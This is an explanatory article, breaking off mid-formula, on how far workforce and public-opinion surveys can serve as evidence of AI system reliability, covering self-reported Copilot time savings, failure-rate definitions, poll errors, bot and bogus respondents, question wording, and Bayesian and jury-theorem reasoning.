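# Using workforce and public opinion surveys as evidence about AI system reliability

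## What do surveys about AI measure, and what is reliability?

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) record people's own reports of whether they use it, how far they trust it, and what they have seen it get right or wrong. Pollsters survey the general public, employers survey their staff, and some AI companies survey their own employees. The answers are often good evidence about attitudes and habits. People also cite them as evidence of whether AI systems work, but their value for that purpose is much less clear. A respondent can sincerely report that a tool saves time and be mistaken, or can be right about one tool and one task while the headline is about AI in general.

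A British trial shows how a survey answer can turn into a technical claim. From October to December 2024, twelve government organisations gave 20,000 staff M365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, took the trial as proof of a productivity boost, saying in ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* that "AI tools are saving civil servants time every day". Microsoft cited the same 26 minutes as a demonstration of "what's possible when people are empowered with the right tools".

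The 26-minute figure came from users' own estimates, not from timing their work. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose a band for the time Copilot saved them on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service averaged the responses, using the midpoint of each band and 60 minutes for the top one. It described the savings as self-reported, but Kyle and Microsoft left that out of their remarks.

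The figure may still be roughly right. The Department for Work and Pensions evaluated the same tool and estimated that it saved 19 minutes a day, as Markson (2026) reported in *Copilot trial*. But neither number measures how often Copilot did a job correctly. Time savings also depend on how fast a tool is and how easily users spot its errors, so a tool can save time despite failing often or waste time despite never failing.

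### Reliability, capability and failure

Reliability is how consistently a system does a stated task correctly under stated conditions. For example, an office might use Copilot to list every action agreed in a half-hour meeting, with the right person's name against each. Capability is what a system can do at its best, even if it doesn't do it every time. If Copilot produces a perfect list from a chaotic two-hour meeting once in five attempts, it has the capability, but its reliability at that task is poor.

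The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, tasks, hours or miles in which they could have occurred. The choice of this second number, the denominator, can change the rate considerably. If the office checks 200 meeting lists and finds ten with one wrong name each, the failure rate is 5% per meeting. If those meetings produced 1,000 action items, the rate is also 1% per item. Both rates are correct, and a reader who sees only "ten errors" can't calculate either of them.

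An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. If a system gets a name wrong and a colleague corrects it, the error is a failure but not an incident. It becomes an incident if it sends a confidential file to a stranger and somebody logs it. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite an incident in which Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which led to a legal case.

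These three engineers accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The evidence stops being valid once the model, its documents or its tools change materially. By that standard, the 26-minute figure was not a reliability claim, because nobody had defined what would count as a Copilot failure. The definition is not always obvious. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the question to a human, but an office that needed the list by noon might count this as a failure.

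Two systems with the same failure rate can also behave very differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successes *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks. Suppose one assistant always succeeds at writing up short meetings and always fails on long ones, while another succeeds half the time on either, at random. With equal numbers of short and long meetings, both fail on 50% of attempts, but the first scores 1 for consistency, because *p* is always 1 or 0, and the second scores 0. Users can plan around the first assistant's failures by writing up long meetings themselves.

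Consistency in this sense is only part of reliability, since an assistant that failed every time would also score 1. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure robustness (whether performance holds when conditions change), predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad the failures are). Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Developers have since released stronger models, so the size of that gap may have changed, but capability and reliability are still separate quantities.

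### Four kinds of question

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial and studied its own staff more closely. For its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 licence holders kept a diary of their Copilot use, most of them for one week in November 2024. The diary included all four kinds of question that matter here.

| Kind of question | Wording | Answers |
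|---|---|---|
| Concern question (worry, trust or approval) | "Overall, how satisfied are you with M365 Copilot?" | 72% satisfied or very satisfied |
| Belief about the system | "Overall, how useful is M365 Copilot in your day-to-day work activities?" | 80% at least somewhat useful |
| Experience report | Have you "encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact?" | 22% yes, 43% no, 11% unsure |
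| Counterfactual estimate | "how many hours would you expect this task to have taken" without Copilot? | For data analysis, 2 hours more on average than with it |

Questions about concern or satisfaction measure how respondents feel. Someone who reports being satisfied is satisfied, but people can be satisfied with an unreliable tool if its mistakes are easy to fix. Respondents' beliefs about the system can be true or false, but they may come from anywhere, including long use, one bad experience, a colleague or the news.

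Experience reports come closest to measuring reliability because they concern events. But the 22% is a share of people, not outputs, so it isn't a failure rate. People answered yes whether they had seen one false statement in three months or fifty. The Department for Business and Trade also found in interviews that people who used Copilot little tended to report few inaccuracies, as one would expect whatever the tool's failure rate. Another 22% of respondents skipped the question, and the evaluators could not tell whether those respondents had seen no errors, forgotten them or been unable to recognise them.

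Of the four, counterfactual estimates are the weakest as observations, because what they estimate never happened. They also depend on what is counted as lost time. The two hours saved on data analysis fell to 0.6 when the department's analysts counted work on unused outputs, and tasks people took on only because they had Copilot, as lost time. The evaluators then watched eleven people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and a second analyst scored the results blind. In Excel, the Copilot users were slower (25 minutes against about 20.5) and less accurate (1.5 out of 5 against 2.7). In summarising reports, they were far faster and more accurate. Eleven people across four tasks are too few to settle anything, and the department treats the exercise as supplementary, but the Excel result does run in the opposite direction to the diaries.

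Some survey answers that look like reports of experience are counterfactual estimates. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of poll results from August 2026, reports that 62% of workers across 32 countries credit AI with saving them time on the job over the past year. Workers can only estimate this saving, because they did not experience how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

Public opinion researchers make a related distinction between what people think, what they feel and how they act. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) examined a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies. They found that the vast majority of questions in its public opinion surveys concern what people think, which covers knowledge and evaluative beliefs. AI polls therefore mostly record beliefs, which are only loosely tied to actual events.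 Such polls still suit the researchers' purposes, such as giving the public a voice in policy or tracking social effects that are hard to measure otherwise.

### Who answers

What a survey question measures depends on who answers it. Many members of the general public have never knowingly used the system in question, so they answer from what they have heard. Ipsos reports that 54% of adults across 32 countries say AI products have profoundly changed their daily lives, which is a finding about how people see their lives. Users have direct experience of the system, but only from their own use of it.

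Some workers whose jobs involve an AI system do not operate it themselves. They may check its output, deal with its mistakes or work alongside someone who relies on it, and they can notice things that the user misses. In the Copilot pilot, the Department for Business and Trade questioned six people who had no licence but whose colleagues did. These six had noticed no improvement in productivity, although many licence holders reported saving time. Six people is a very small sample, but they were judging the work as recipients.

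A developer's own staff are a special case because they may see unreleased models, internal test results and failures that never reach the public, but may also have careers and shares that depend on the product. Developers also survey people other than their staff. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study by the AI developer Anthropic, covering more than 80,000 people around the world, in which unreliability was the concern people named most often. Those answers show that errors matter to people, but they don't measure how often errors occur.

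### Why "AI" is too broad

Dreksler and colleagues call AI "a varied and shifting concept". One respondent may be thinking of a chatbot, another of a driverless car. Even if every respondent had in mind a leading language model answering factual questions, there would be no single level of reliability to report.

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The following month,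 its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A careless reader will take 59% to mean that the model gets 59% of questions wrong. It means that, among the questions the model did not answer correctly, it guessed wrongly on 59% and held back or gave a partial answer on the rest. To get the share of all questions, multiply by the share missed:

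wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or just under 5% of all questions. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that it got about 65% right and about 17% wrong. Opus therefore had more right answers than Carbon, but more than three times as many wrong ones. Which model is more reliable depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure, and the user has to decide that before looking at the scores.

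The numbers also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI model and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, and the rate had risen again to 59% by November. Reliability at one task is also a poor guide to reliability at another. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. A poll on whether "AI" gives accurate answers averages over these differences between models and tasks, and over people's memories of models they no longer use.

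### Measuring reliability without a survey

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. It allows direct comparison between models, but it becomes less useful over time because questions that most models answer correctly no longer distinguish between them. Artificial Analysis removed such questions from its test in October 2026, which lowered most scores even though no model had become worse.

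In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign some people to work with the system and others to work without it, then compare time and quality. The comparison group means that no one has to estimate how the work would have gone without the system. Trials are expensive and therefore often small, and in a small trial a difference in skill between the groups can look like an effect of the tool. The Department for Business and Trade gave this warning about the eleven workers it observed, whom it had matched by role but not randomly assigned.

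An audit measures a failure rate directly by checking a sample of real outputs against the truth. Its main weakness is that the checker can be wrong. For example, Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge whether AI agents had broken their constraints, so any errors in its judgments would affect the count of violations.

Usage logs count how often people use a tool, which surveys usually do not measure and which is needed to calculate time saved per use. At the Department for Business and Trade, Microsoft's dashboard recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. If those users saved 26 minutes a day, the cross-government survey figure, each action would have saved about 23 minutes. The survey may have drawn heavier users, people may have overestimated the time they saved, or both may be true. The logs are not enough to tell which, because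 they record that someone used the tool but not whether the output was right.

Incident records collect reports of harm and near-harm. They are useful for learning how systems fail, even though they miss many events. They rarely include exposure, the amount of use that produced the incidents, so ten incidents in ten thousand uses look the same as ten in ten billion. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use incident narratives only to classify causes, and they want registries to publish the number of systems deployed, task-hours or tool calls so that people can calculate incident rates.

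## What can make a poll misstate what people think?

Comparing a poll with audits and benchmarks can show whether people are right about an AI system, but only if the poll recorded their opinions correctly. Pollsters can miss part of the population, get replies mainly from an unusual part of it, word a question so that it favours one answer, or mishandle the answers afterwards. They usually publish a margin of error as a guide to accuracy, but it doesn't cover any of these faults.

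### What the margin of error covers

A pollster who questions 1,000 people instead of a whole country will get a slightly different result with each new sample. That variation is sampling error. For people picked at random, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share giving a particular answer and *n* is the number of people questioned. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if pollsters drew many samples in the same way, about 95% of the results would fall within the margin of error of the true figure. If 50% of 1,000 people give that answer, 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 is 0.00025. Its square root is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or about 3 percentage points.

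The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The margin is also wider for any subgroup. If the poll includes 100 people who use AI at work, a result of 50% among them has a margin of about 10 points.

The margin of error formula assumes random selection and truthful answers. The polling company YouGov gave a margin of about 3% for an April 2023 poll of 1,000 American citizens on AI and human extinction, although the respondents came from a panel of volunteers. YouGov matched and weighted them to resemble the population, and the margin is meaningful only if this made the sample representative. If it didn't, adding more volunteers would not help. A poll of 100,000 volunteers would have a calculated margin of 0.3 points and could still be off by 20 points.

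### Whom pollsters reach, and who answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, picks home addresses at random and sends invitations there by post, as its head of methods explains in the organisation's *Q&A*. Nobody can sign up uninvited. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, often through an online advertisement offering a reward.

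Even a random sample misses the people who don't reply, and fewer people now reply, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026). Nonresponse distorts a result when the people who answer differ from those who don't. In YouGov's poll, 63% of those who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never did. If a population were split evenly between these two groups, the true figure would be 50%. But if the frequent users were twice as likely to answer, they would make up two-thirds of the sample and the poll would show 54%. That error is larger than the 3-point margin of error, and surveying more people would not reduce it.

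Pollsters correct such imbalances by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Weighting works well for age or education, because a census gives each group's share of the population. Nobody has a census of AI users, so a pollster may not know that the sample contains too many of them.

Opt-in samples also attract people who only want the reward, and who try to finish quickly and make no effort to answer truthfully. Pew calls them bogus respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 American opt-in respondents four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a class of icebreaker of which only two ever existed. Another 9% said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920,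 and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. In all, 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

Many bogus respondents say yes whatever the question is. In a poll about AI, they would inflate both the share who say AI has harmed them and the share who say it has saved them time. Estimates of rare events are distorted most, because false reports can outnumber true ones.

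The effect on a headline figure can be large. In December 2023, an opt-in survey reported that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". A month later, Pew Research Center (2024) asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question in the same words and got 3%. On opposition to legal abortion, the figures for young adults were 48% and 23%. Other differences between the samples could also have contributed to these gaps, but Pew had already found that bogus respondents are especially common among people who claim to be young.

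Pew says that opt-in polls can match probability samples when estimating what all adults think about something familiar, such as the president's performance. But *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) found that bogus respondents could move even approval ratings by several points.

### Automated respondents

Software can now fake survey answers more convincingly than careless people do. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that reads each page of an online survey and passes the questions to a language model, along with an invented age, income, education and home state. The program keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. It also imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and makes typing errors.

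Westwood tested the program in 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. It failed ten, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon, so trap questions like Mercer's probably wouldn't catch it. When Westwood gave it tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, it declined 97.7% of the time.

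Westwood also calculated how many fake respondents it would take to change the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 people, and between 10 and 52 fake respondents were enough. Few are needed when a race is close. A candidate who is 1 point ahead in a poll of 1,600 leads by 16 respondents, so adding 17 fake supporters of the rival would reverse the result.

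None of this measures how many such programs take surveys in practice. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than remaining in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's identity, device and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, which prevents others from checking the central results.

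Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, funded a study that tried to count survey responses written by software. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. On a thirteenth platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the share was about 16%, which the researchers attributed mostly to older, cruder bots. Prolific's detection tool had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, so the test is weak evidence that the tool would catch a program designed to escape detection. The study also used participants with good records, who may be less likely than newcomers to be fake.

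A more common problem may be real people who let a chatbot write their answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory repeatedly received answers that were evidently written by AI, in up to 45% of submissions. In a survey about AI, such an answer replaces the respondent's opinion with a chatbot's text.

Random recruitment removes most of the financial motive for fraud. Pew estimates that someone using five fake accounts to take opt-in surveys could make $30,000 a month, while using AI to answer Pew's own surveys, which recruit people at random, would earn about $22.

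### How the question is worded

Real people can also give sincere answers about things they know nothing about. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be kept or repealed. The act did not exist, but a third of respondents gave a firm opinion on it, according to the University of Cincinnati's news item *Vanity Fair* (2019). Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions". When interviewers gave people the option of saying they had no opinion before asking the question, the share who gave one fell to about one in ten.

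Many questions about AI carry the same risk, because few respondents know the model or proposal in question. In March 2023, for example, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems, and pollsters soon asked Americans whether they agreed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran one of the polls, warned that the subject was new to most respondents and that their answers might be pseudo-opinions.

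| Poll, April 2023 | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 20,810 adults | The letter, its 1,000 signatories and their fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, a third of 1,000 citizens | The same words | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, another third | The pause alone | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, the remaining third | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | "Some" technology leaders for, others against | 51% | 25% |

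YouGov randomly assigned the three wordings in its second poll and concluded that they made little difference. But with about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 4 or 5 points.

Two YouGov polls used the same wording but found 69% support in the first and 61% in the second, a larger gap than sampling error would explain. The first poll came out just after the letter, covered a slightly different population and put its questions in a different order, and any of these could have mattered. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral question and found 51% support, but it also used another panel and recorded 20% of people as neutral, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The exact level of support is uncertain, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least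 two to one in every version.

Other AI questions have produced much bigger gaps. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind, and Rethink Priorities had offered more finely graded answers. But wording can't explain all the differences between the two organisations' results, because they used very similar words to ask whether a federal agency should regulate AI and got 55% and 70% in favour.

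Naming a danger can raise concern about it. YouGov found that 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending, whatever the cause. Later in the same poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it.

The order of the answers matters too. Mercer asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the United States, and 43% chose the option opposing this when it was listed first, compared with 34% when it was listed second. Removing the people who had failed the trap questions cut the gap from 9 points to 4. Pollsters can randomise the order, as Mercer did, so that the effect doesn't favour one answer.

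### Wording effects among experts

Question wording can also affect the answers of experts and of AI developers' staff. AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). It asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

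The forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much, but they suggest possible reasons. Before the occupation question, respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought the occupation question was about when employers would actually replace people, although it included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

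That last misreading is easy to make. A later review of forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the occupation date as requiring "economic deployment", which the question expressly excluded.

Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked for dates. They gave some researchers fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one, and gave others fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities. For the task milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

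These forecasts are now three years old. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of prediction) expected it in 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

The 2050 date and the earlier 2047 date come from surveys that put different questions to different people, so the difference between them doesn't show that experts had become slightly more cautious. The institute's definition covers only non-physical work and requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their tasks. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, assuming this would happen before 2100.

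The format of an answer can matter more than the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Bouchard (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the first figure is 750,000 times the second. Connacher Murphy, one of the institute's researchers, replied that this reflects the special difficulty of eliciting very small probabilities, so it does not show how large ordinary wording effects are.

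### How pollsters process the answers

After collecting answers, pollsters remove suspect respondents, weight the rest and turn the results into a headline. Each step can add or remove errors. Mercer tested three ways of removing bogus respondents. Before screening, 7% of the sample had said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Trap questions cut that share to 1%, and a commercial screening service cut it to 2%. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a voter file raised it to 12%, mainly because this removed many honest people who had declined to give their details.

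Screening out bogus respondents made Mercer's election estimate worse. The unscreened sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, when Trump had won by about 2 points. Screening with trap questions gave Harris a 3-point lead, and using the screening service gave her a 6-point lead. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, while the bogus ones tended to say that they had voted for Trump, so the two errors had largely cancelled out in the unscreened sample. A poll can therefore be right by luck, and although election polls can eventually be checked against the vote count, no such count exists for what people think about AI.

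Researchers can also misdescribe a poll's result. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panel members would choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard and others objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who thinks that result is only slightly more likely than not. Murphy defended reading the answers as probabilities, but the institute later changed its report to describe them as predicted votes.

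### Who pays, and what good practice corrects

A sponsor can influence a survey without changing the answers, by choosing the subject, the population, the wording or which results to publish. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought the AI Impacts survey was biased towards alarm. They pointed to its questions and to its funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about catastrophic AI. The funding is a reason to read the questions closely, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong. Grace and colleagues published their questions and reported the 69-year gap themselves, which gave critics much of the information they needed to assess the survey.

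Commercial interests are just as relevant. Prolific sells access to respondents, so a finding that few of them are chatbots is good for its business, and two of the study's authors work there. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to work on the study, pointed out that the company had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not check its detection tool. Pew has an interest too, since it relies on the more expensive kind of sample and publishes research on the faults of the cheaper kind. Its trap questions are still persuasive, because readers don't have to trust Pew to know that far fewer than one in ten Americans have been to the Space Station. The same caution applies when an AI vendor surveys its customers about how much time its products save them.

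Readers can check for many of these faults if pollsters publish the full questionnaire, the recruitment method and the number of people they removed. Random recruitment keeps out people who enrol repeatedly for money, and a "don't know" option reduces pseudo-opinions. Neither makes up for poor weighting, which Pew blames for large errors in some recent election polls that used probability samples. Testing several wordings on random groups shows how large the effect of wording is, if the groups are big enough, but doesn't remove it.

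Repeating a question is also useful. If its wording adds 5 points to support every year, the poll still measures the change from year to year correctly, even though the level is wrong, as long as the sample and question order stay the same. Dreksler and colleagues found few high-quality studies of this kind on AI and too little use of previously validated questions.

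## When is a common opinion about AI evidence about the AI?

A survey result is evidence that an AI system is unreliable only to the extent that the result is more likely if the system is unreliable than if it is reliable. If most people would call a chatbot unreliable whether or not it was, even an accurate poll showing that they do is no reason to trust the chatbot less.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes this test exact:

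odds after the survey = odds before the survey × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the system is unreliable divided by the probability that it is reliable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the survey result if the system is unreliable divided by its probability if the system is reliable. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the system is reliable.

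Suppose a manager thinks an AI office assistant is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, so the odds are 1 to 1. The manager then reads that most of the public worries about AI. People worry about AI for many reasons, so this result might have a probability of 0.9 if the assistant is unreliable and 0.8 if it is reliable. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so the odds that the assistant is unreliable become 1.125 to 1, which is a probability of 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%.

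Suppose the manager instead sees a survey in which many of the assistant's users describe specific failures, such as a wrong total in a particular spreadsheet. If this result has a probability of 0.6 when the assistant is unreliable and 0.1 when it is reliable, the ratio is 6, and the manager's belief that the assistant is unreliable rises to 6/7, or about 86%. All four probabilities are illustrative. In this example, the second survey is stronger evidence because a reliable assistant would rarely produce that result, even though an unreliable one is also less likely to produce it than the first result (0.6 against 0.9).

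The result also depends on the starting odds. A manager who began with a 10% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9, would end at 6 to 9, or 40%, after the second survey.

Some polls about people's worries may even have a ratio below 1. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans how much eight possible outcomes of AI concerned them, and the average answer was 4.45 on a 7-point scale. The greatest concern, that people could use realistic fake photos and audio to manipulate an election, is a fear of AI that works well. Almost 40% were "extremely concerned" about it.

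### What makes an answer informative

The likelihood ratio is high when people's answers depend on how the system performs, and close to 1 when they would answer the same way regardless. Experience of the system is therefore the first requirement. Suppose 60% of users would report a serious failure if the system were unreliable and 10% if it were reliable. Suppose also that 30% of non-users would report one in either case, because they are repeating what they have heard. The ratio for one respondent picked at random then depends on how many respondents are users:

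| Respondents who used the system | Report a failure if it is unreliable | Report a failure if it is reliable | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| 50% | 45% | 20% | 2.25 |
| 10% | 33% | 28% | 1.18 |

Users also have to be able to notice failures. Someone who has a chatbot translate a letter into a language they can't read will be as satisfied with a bad translation as with a good one. Other failures become visible only later, or never. A recruiter who uses AI to screen applicants doesn't find out how the rejected ones would have done in the job, so the recruiter's opinion of the screening can't depend on whether it rejected good applicants.

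Respondents must also have no reason to distort their answers. Employees who fear losing their jobs to AI may exaggerate its failures, while employees whose manager chose the tool may play them down. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) illustrates how much difference an interest can make with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have studied more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But if a sponsor would publish a favourable conclusion almost regardless of how good the drug is, that conclusion has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An unfavourable conclusion is much stronger evidence because it goes against the sponsor's interest.

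Sometimes an answer depends more on who is responding than on the technology. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median answer to a very similar question was 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the surveys, but much of the gap is probably due to the audience having chosen to attend an event on the subject.

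### Can numbers make up for weak answers?

Even if each survey answer is weak evidence, a thousand of them together might be strong evidence. The classic argument for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it, the theorem applies to a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

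If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Asking more people therefore makes the majority opinion more accurate only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

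The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as "Did this tool make more errors in March than in February?" It doesn't apply to "Are you worried about AI?", which is about the respondent.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a reason to doubt that people often do worse than chance. Anyone who discovers that they are usually wrong can improve by reversing their answers. But people can discover this only if they learn whether their answers were right, and many who answer polls about AI never do.

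Condorcet's assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. Pollsters question people separately, but their answers can still share an error if they have a common cause. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer caught on camera. Nearly all the jurors would vote to convict, even if they had never spoken to each other. Similarly, thousands of respondents may have seen the same video of a chatbot giving an absurd answer, perhaps from a model its developer has since replaced.

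Even a little copying can cancel the accuracy a group gains from its size. In one model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise uses their own judgement. If each person alone is right with probability *p*, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows only when the probability of following the leader is below 1 − 1/(2*p*). For *p* = 0.6, that limit is one in six. If people follow the leader one time in five, then when the leader is wrong, each of them is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, and the majority of a large crowd will almost certainly be wrong too. With a leader who is right 60% of the time, the majority of a million people would also be right about 60% of the time.

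Dietrich and Spiekermann also prove a more realistic theorem, in which people do well on most questions but badly on those where the shared evidence is misleading. In this theorem, larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below 100%.

### How much correlated answers are worth

Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show when a second opinion adds anything to a first. If Ann says a tool is unreliable and Bob agrees, the ratio for Ann's statement has to be multiplied by a second ratio:

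probability that Bob agrees with Ann if she is right / probability that Bob agrees with Ann if she is wrong

If Bob repeats whatever Ann says about an AI tool, he agrees with her whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he repeats only 40% of what she says, as long as he is equally likely to repeat her when she is wrong. His opinion adds evidence only if he has some chance of catching her mistakes, for instance because he has tried the tool himself.

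Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that people may treat opinions as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that the same third parties very often influence people working in the same field, so independence is a poor default. His objection is even stronger for public opinion about AI, because the public gets much of its information about AI from the same news stories.

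For numerical estimates, Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* people's errors all have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has the correlation *r*, the error of their average has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

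The average of *m* independent people would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the formula that Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, attribute to Clemen and Winkler:

equivalent number of independent people = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

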